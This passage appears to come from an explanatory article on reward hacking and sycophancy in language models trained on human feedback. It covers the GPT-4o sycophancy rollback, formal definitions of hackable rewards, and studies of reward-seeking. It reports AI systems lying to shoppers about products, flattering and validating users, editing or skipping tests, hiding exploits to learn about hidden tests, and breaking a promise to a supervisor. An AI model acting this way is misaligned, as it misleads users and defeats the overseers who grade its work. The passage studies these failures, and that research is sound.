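| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends partly on how the user expects things to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available has it. If the assistant admits this, the shopper buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the shopper expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. The lie is therefore rated one point higher than the truth at the end of the conversation, but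 one point lower after delivery. A simulated outcome can be used instead of the real one, even if the simulation is imperfect, provided its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper.

The participants never tried the original model, so the human study compares only two kinds of training and can't show that immediate feedback made the assistant worse than it was before training. But in the simulations, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero.

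Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback told shoppers. When the assistant had no information about the feature the shopper wanted, the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that it could still largely tell what was true but had stopped reporting it. A language model classified the claims and the training feedback was simulated, so these figures measure how much correctness fell after training on a plausible imitation of human approval.

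### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become sycophantic. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model congratulated the user on stepping into something very big.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT,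 and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights can greatly change what the generator produces, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. The candid answer leads by 0.5 points with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.25 with equal weights. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal generator gives the candid answer 99% of the time under the first weighting and 8% under the second. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

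The checks before release mostly measured quick verdicts or looked for faults other than sycophancy, which no test measured. Offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, comparing the models on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

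Over the first weekend, the company monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began the full withdrawal on Monday. According to the second account, the model was not only flattering users but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI therefore overruled the trial largely out of concern for users' welfare. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back models if testers' impressions are bad, even when user trials look good.

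Neither account gives figures from the trial or reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check the signal's role. The diagnosis is still plausible, and it comes from the people with the best access to the evidence.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces in more detail the source of a less serious habit, its models' tendency to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started counting verbal tics.

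One of the personalities ChatGPT then offered, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Training applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. One likely route is that OpenAI trained the model on its own outputs, which made the habit more common and put more goblins into the next set of training examples. OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI instructed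 it not to mention goblins when used for coding.

In OpenAI's view, a single mention of a goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A rater comparing two answers might sincerely prefer the one with the goblin, and no single comparison would show that users would tire of goblins after many answers. The same is true of stock phrases, emojis and compliments, because a reward model scores each answer separately while a regular user sees many.

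### Do people prefer agreeable answers that serve them worse?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those who talked to the endorsing assistant were about 25% more convinced afterwards that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated its responses 9% higher in quality.

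Nobody could check who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support. In two further experiments, with 1,605 people, participants imagined being someone in a written dispute whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. A reply that took their side again made them more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, and the effects were larger than in the live conversations.

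A quick preference for agreement can also coincide with a small downside later. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

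In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one kind of assistant or to none. Those with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and they didn't spend less time with others, so this is evidence of only a small harm to welfare.

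A user may also be unable to tell which assistant serves them worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that supported their mistaken beliefs and another that corrected those beliefs. The students performed significantly worse with the first and kept more of their misconceptions, but they rated the two equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% noticed no difference. The study was small, but because each student used both chatbots, the comparison was more sensitive than one between two separate groups.

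More sycophancy doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and also with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, the model still ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% if told to be strongly sycophantic.

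In conversations with 200 people about public policy, the accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. Human approval may therefore level off as agreement increases, while a reward model that has learned a simple bonus for agreement keeps giving higher scores. Strong optimisation would then produce more agreement than even hurried raters want.

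Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed, rather than the disagreement itself.

These experiments show which behaviour people's ratings would favour, but not what training on those ratings would produce, because the assistants were instructed how to behave. Training could turn even a 54.6% majority into near-uniform behaviour, as with the 65% preference for long answers.

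### What people really do want

Much of what reward models encourage is worth having. Stiennon and colleagues stopped their final training well before the decline. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred in 43%. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

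Length accounted for part of this success but not most of it. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to human ones by about 5 points, to about 65%. Some of the extra length was useful, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and the trained models improved most on coverage of the important points. Treating all of the extra length as exploitation assumes that people shouldn't want more information. Using lists isn't necessarily exploitation either, since people favoured them about as often as reward models did in controlled comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

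A friendly manner also seems fairly harmless. In one of their experiments with written disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the content. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. The endorsement caused the harm, so a developer could in principle keep the warmth and train away the unearned agreement.

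Candour also brings no benefit when there is little to correct. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. In a language model's blind grading, the final emails were of almost the same quality across all four versions. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

A generator can annoy users without exploiting its reward model, by behaving exactly as its training labels specified. Lambert recalls that several chat models of 2023 refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. He attributes this largely to the developers' guidelines and choice of data.

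### When the departure is large, small or absent

For factual answers, a short calculation shows when training is likely to raise approval without raising correctness. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that people approve a right answer, and b the chance that they approve a wrong one. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose people approve of 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half the answers are right, so overall approval is 60%. Getting another 10% of answers right would raise overall approval by 4 points. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 50% of them, would raise it by 5 points. If 90% of answers were already right, the same change would add only 1 point. If people caught every wrong answer, however well it was argued, making wrong answers more convincing would not raise approval at all.

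The departure from correctness should therefore be largest when the generator often fails and its failures are hard to spot, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The result of training also depends on which improvement is easier to learn. Giving raters more time or better tools for checking reduces b. A more accurate reward model doesn't, because it only predicts the same mistaken approval more closely.

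How far exploitation departs from users' later satisfaction depends more on timing. The departure is large when users rate an answer before its consequences arrive and the answer itself shapes what they expect, as with the false claims about televisions. Collecting ratings after the outcome removed most of the harm in that case, but it would be slow for advice about a career or a marriage, where the outcome may take years. To detect habits that become tiresome only with repetition, raters need to judge many answers together.

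How far exploitation departs from raters' quick verdicts depends on how hard the developer optimises. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers carefully, found little or no departure under light optimisation and severe departure when optimisation continued. These departures are also the easiest to find, since a few dozen people reading the outputs would probably notice them. The four standards agree most closely when raters can see everything that matters before they vote, as when a summary appears beside its source or a program fails to run.

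## When exploiting a reward model counts as reward hacking

Researchers usually diagnose reward hacking when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This test doesn't compare the generator with the model it started from, so it can flag a generator that is still much better than that model.

In the earlier three-output example, a rare spike scores highest but has the lowest true value. Lowering the penalty weight β from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the optimal generator's mean proxy reward from 0.81 to 1.23 and lowers its mean true value from 0.44 to 0.38. This is reward hacking by the everyday test, but the generator's mean true value is still about twice the reference model's, which is 0.195. Whether the generator has hacked its reward therefore depends on what we compare it with, and this differs between the formal definitions.

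### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of rewards, not to a trained model. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average proxy and true rewards that a generator π earns. The pair is hackable if there are two possible generators, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

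Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. It may leave the true reward unchanged.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If each policy available to the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is not hackable, because no switch between policies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

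The harmless case can become harmful if the robot is able to act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms on 90% of days and does nothing on the rest, which earns an average of 1.8 proxy points and 2.7 true points a day. If it switches to cleaning only the attic and bedroom every day, the proxy reward rises to 2 but the true reward falls to 2.

Language models sample their outputs, so even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. For example, a reward model might score three answers 0, 1.5 and 2 when their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A generator that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% averages 1.2 on both measures. If it switches to always giving the middle answer, its average score rises to 1.5 but its average true reward falls to 1.

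Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, meaning all the ways of choosing outputs at random, the only unhackable pairs are trivial. For a generator that gives one answer to a prompt, the argument is short:

1. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some generator then earns the most on both rewards, and another earns the least on both.
2. Mix the two, using the best generator with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise in a straight line from minimum to maximum.
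3. Any other generator earns the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = a, and the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = b.
4. If a and b differ, the mixture halfway between them earns more than this generator on one reward and less on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. So a equals b for every generator, and the two rewards rank all generators identically.

An unhackable proxy is therefore either constant, which makes it useless for training, or equivalent to the true reward. The same is true for an agent that acts over many steps, but the proof is harder because averaging policies' action probabilities at each step isn't the same as picking one policy at random and following it throughout. The conclusion also holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones.

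The theorem covers any set containing a policy that can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The generators within a given KL divergence of the reference model form such a set, so limiting the divergence can't make a reward model unhackable in this sense, though it can reduce the damage from a flawed one.

For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs of true and proxy rewards always exist. For example, a developer choosing among ten saved checkpoints needs only a proxy that never scores a worse checkpoint above a better one.

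Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is too strict to test whether something has gone wrong. A hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking, since training may never find the two policies that reveal the conflict. The definition is also symmetric, so an excellent behaviour with a low proxy score counts as much as a terrible one with a high score, although training is much less likely to find the first. Learned reward models are "almost certainly hackable", including the one that made InstructGPT better than GPT-3. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate the policy before deployment, rather than trust the reward as a specification of what they want.

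### Doing worse than the starting model

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a definition of reward hacking that fits realistic cases must meet two requirements. It should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It should also specify how low the true reward must fall, because mediocre results from an imperfect proxy aren't necessarily hacking.

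A base policy meets both requirements. In RLHF this is the reference model. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

c = average under the base policy of [(proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true)/σ_true], with c > 0

Here σ_proxy and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy.

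One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. Training on speed alone breaks this correlation and makes commutes longer than under the base policy.

In the three-output example, proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.89 under the reference model, so the reward model qualifies as a proxy. At β = 1.2 the generator is still better than the reference model, so it isn't hacking by this definition, but it starts hacking once β falls below about 1.03.

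Whether a generator is reward hacking can depend on which reference model it is compared with. If developers replace the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1, a generator could be worse than the latest reference model but better than the original. The threshold is also lenient, because a generator could lose almost all its gains from training without crossing it.

### What a χ² penalty adds to the KL penalty

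Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a remedy. They prove that the gain in proxy reward, minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, gives a guaranteed minimum for the gain in true reward. The penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of KL divergence. For a generator answering one prompt,

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π0(y) − 1

where π is the generator and π0 the reference model.

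A short calculation shows where such a guarantee comes from. Rescale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it and has variance 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in how often each output appears can raise the average error by at most √((1 − c²) × χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from true reward, so

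true gain ≥ (σ_true / c) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

In the three-output example with β = 2, χ² is 0.44 and the formula guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.18. It actually rises by 0.21. With β = 1, χ² is about 40 and the lower bound is −0.07, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain, and true value falls by 0.07. The KL divergence rises only from 0.10 to 1.20 nats between these two settings, so it is a much weaker warning sign than χ².

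KL divergence and χ² differ most for rare outputs with enormous scores. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a generator could gain the same average reward from increasingly rare and large errors with almost no increase in KL divergence. But as the errors grow from 1,000 to one million, χ² rises from about 1,000 to about 1,000,000, so a χ² penalty heavily penalizes the catastrophic Goodhart effect described by Kwa and colleagues.

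The penalty also changes which generator is optimal. Maximising the average score minus λχ² gives

π(y) = π0(y) × [1 + (r(y) − mean r) / (2λ)]

as long as no probability becomes negative. Under a KL penalty an output's probability grows exponentially with its score, but here it grows in a straight line. With λ at 0.102, the optimal generator in the three-output example gives good outputs 97% of the time and the spike 3%, for a mean true value of 1.85. No KL penalty gets above about 0.44. The spike is only three times as high as the good output here, which helps. If it scored 600, the same formula would give it 75% of the outputs at the point where ordinary outputs disappear.

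For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions two policies would take. If a driving policy steers very slightly further to one side, its actions barely change, but the car may end up off the road. For a language model that gives one answer to a prompt, the usual KL penalty already compares whole answers, so only the change from KL to χ² matters.

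In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, training with a penalty on occupancy measures improved true reward in every setting. The χ² version often led to higher true reward than the KL version and tended to be less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

Applying the guarantee requires knowing c, which is hard to estimate when spikes exist. An output that appears once in a billion answers and scores a million points too high adds 1,000 to the variance of the scores, enough to greatly lower the correlation. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost certainly not include that output, so the measured correlation would still look high.

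### Cheating on the task in the prompt

People also use "reward hacking" to mean task gaming, where a model cheats on a task it has been given, for example when a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Anyone can see this behaviour in a transcript, whatever the model was trained on.

A model exploits a misspecified reward when training reinforces a way of scoring highly that the developers wouldn't have wanted the reward to favour. To diagnose this, we need to know what the model does, which reward it was trained on, and what the developers intended.

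Sometimes a model cheats on the task as stated and training rewards it for cheating. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models trained with rewards from an automatic checker on problems where the task was to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The models stopped looking for rules and instead listed the answer for each train, which the checker accepted.

Exploiting a training reward and gaming a task can also occur separately. A generator that flatters users because a reward model overrates flattery has exploited its training reward, but no one gave it a task to cheat on. A model might also learn to cheat without exploiting its training reward, either from documents that describe cheating or from correct rewards that taught it to keep trying by any means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test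 by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This was task gaming, but the transcripts alone don't establish which training caused it.

The distinction affects which fix will work. Correcting a reward model removes the pressure towards flattery, but it won't stop task gaming that has another cause.

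### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking, unlike either of those terms, describes why a model behaves as it does. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

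Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains why reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A well-known boat-racing program learned to hack its reward by spinning in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeker might see that it could write the expected test results into its code, guess that a grader would notice, and solve the problem honestly. This behaviour is fine, but it depends on the model expecting to be caught.

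That dependence makes reward-seeking difficult to measure, because a model that aims for high reward and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating a different grading rule in the prompt isn't a reliable test, since the model may not believe the rule or may recognise that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, memos and textbook passages, all written as though the belief were true. The documents described what a grader or another authority preferred but never showed a model acting on that preference.

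A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred a style and another authority preferred the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the other authority prefers it

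The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

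They then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets, but the results were mixed on the other two.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't complete its work without it. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

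| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

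Training a model to hack its reward also made it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on one style rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one behaviour.

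In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress that neither tendency implies the other. A model could learn the narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without ever considering how its work is graded.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned about the second possibility because their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a null result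 on a new model is hard to interpret. Meinke, who supervised the original study, thinks current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking, but the Olmo result is a reason to be cautious about extending that to every model trained this way.

All these models were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and unit tests were used to grade Redwood's two models. So the results give little direct evidence about generators trained only against a reward model of human preferences.

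### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. The "hackable pair" column shows whether the case itself includes two generators that the proxy and true reward rank in opposite orders.

| Case | Proxy up, gold down | Hackable pair | Worse than base | Exploits a misspecified reward | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring gibberish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Padding that leaves quality unchanged | No | No | No | Yes | No |
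| Flattery that raters like | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Yes, if developers didn't want it | No |
| An overused word in a much-improved generator | Only over many answers | Only over many answers | No | Yes | No |
| A generator past its peak but above its start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A coding agent that skips tests | Needs training data | Yes | Needs training data | Only if training rewarded it | Yes |

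The gibberish row assumes a generator that began with fluent answers. The search by Zhang, Huo and colleagues started from nonsense, so its final outputs were no worse than its first ones. The search therefore wasn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though it did prove that the reward model was hackable.

A generator can exploit a reward model by padding its responses, even if their quality doesn't fall. The working definition at the start counts this as reward hacking because the score rises without any improvement, but both formal definitions require true reward to drop. If readers dislike the extra length, true reward does fall, and the answers in the first two columns become yes.

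The definitions agree on the logic for flattery but don't specify what counts as true reward. If true reward means a rater's quick verdict, flattery raises it and isn't reward hacking. If it means considered judgement or the user's later welfare, the same flattery can be harmful enough to meet every definition in the first three columns.

The formal definitions average the reward over individual answers, so they don't count the annoyance of an overused word when it comes only from repetition, as with OpenAI's goblins. To count it, we have to treat a user's whole history with the generator as a single outcome and assign a true reward to that history.

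For the coding agent, the two rewards are the test results and whether the program works. The pair is hackable because an agent that skips a test can get better test results than an honest attempt would, with a worse program. The other training-based columns can't be filled in until someone finds out what the agent was rewarded for.

The table has no column for reward-seeking because the outputs don't show, in any of the six cases, whether the agent was seeking reward. An agent may skip tests from habit or because it expects a grader to count skipped tests as passed. To tell which, one would have to change the agent's beliefs about the grader and see whether it still skipped tests.

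### Why reward hacking needs no intention

A generator trained against a reward model may have no idea that the reward model exists. The argument that it can still hack its reward has five steps:

1. Training makes an output more common when it scores higher than the generator's other outputs, whether or not it deserves the score.
2. The reward model overrates some outputs that the generator can produce.
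3. Training therefore makes some outputs more common because they are overrated.
4. If these outputs replace equally good or better ones, the proxy reward rises and the generator serves its purpose no better, or worse.
5. Reward hacking means just this kind of change.

The first premise describes how PPO and GRPO work, and neither algorithm refers to the generator's aims. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can study this kind of selection quantitatively. The experiments on gibberish, length and formatting provide plenty of support for the second premise.

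The third premise is a causal claim, which researchers can test by repeating the training with an accurate reward. In the number-puzzle experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the generator got worse when trained with a learned reward model but kept improving when trained with an exact checker. The fourth premise isn't always true, because under light optimisation genuine improvements often outweigh the exploited errors.

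Most disagreement concerns the fifth premise, because "hacking" implies intent in ordinary speech, though the technical term has never required it. Skalse and colleagues' examples include the spinning boat and an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Neither system could have intended anything. Someone who wants to keep "hacking" for deliberate acts could call this "exploitation" without affecting the first four premises.

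A generator's intention affects how it responds when the score is corrected. If it only has a habit of flattery, training with the corrected score should reduce the habit, but a generator that seeks reward may stop flattering and look for something else the grader overrates. Meinke argues that reward-seeking models behave well under oversight and badly once they expect the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

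### Overfitting, distribution shift and blame

Overfitting doesn't fully explain how generators exploit reward models. The generator's high scores carry over to new prompts, which is how Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. Best-of-n can also select overrated answers without training the generator. The reward model may have overfitted to its training comparisons, which is one source of exploitable errors. It can't be the only source, since a reward model that correctly predicts raters' 65% preference for longer answers still leads to answers that are nearly all long.

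Many failures are better described as distribution shift, in which a model is applied to data unlike its training data. The generator's outputs move away from those in the comparisons. But ordinary shift would produce errors in both directions, and training selects the ones that raise the score. Suppose all unfamiliar outputs are equally good, and a reward model overrates half of them by 2 points and underrates the other half by 2, so the average error is zero. At β = 1, the optimal generator produces overrated outputs 98% of the time, and the average error rises to 1.93. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce a high score, since random strings scored low in the gibberish experiment.

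A third objection is that the fault lies in the reward model, because the generator only did what it was trained to do. This is right about blame, and it is a good reason to look for a fix in the reward model, the labels or the developers' choice of objective. But a flawed reward model may do little harm if it is only used to grade ordinary outputs, and the same training with an accurate reward doesn't produce the failure. Reward hacking happens when strong optimisation reaches an error in the reward model, so weaker optimisation can prevent it even if nobody fixes the error.
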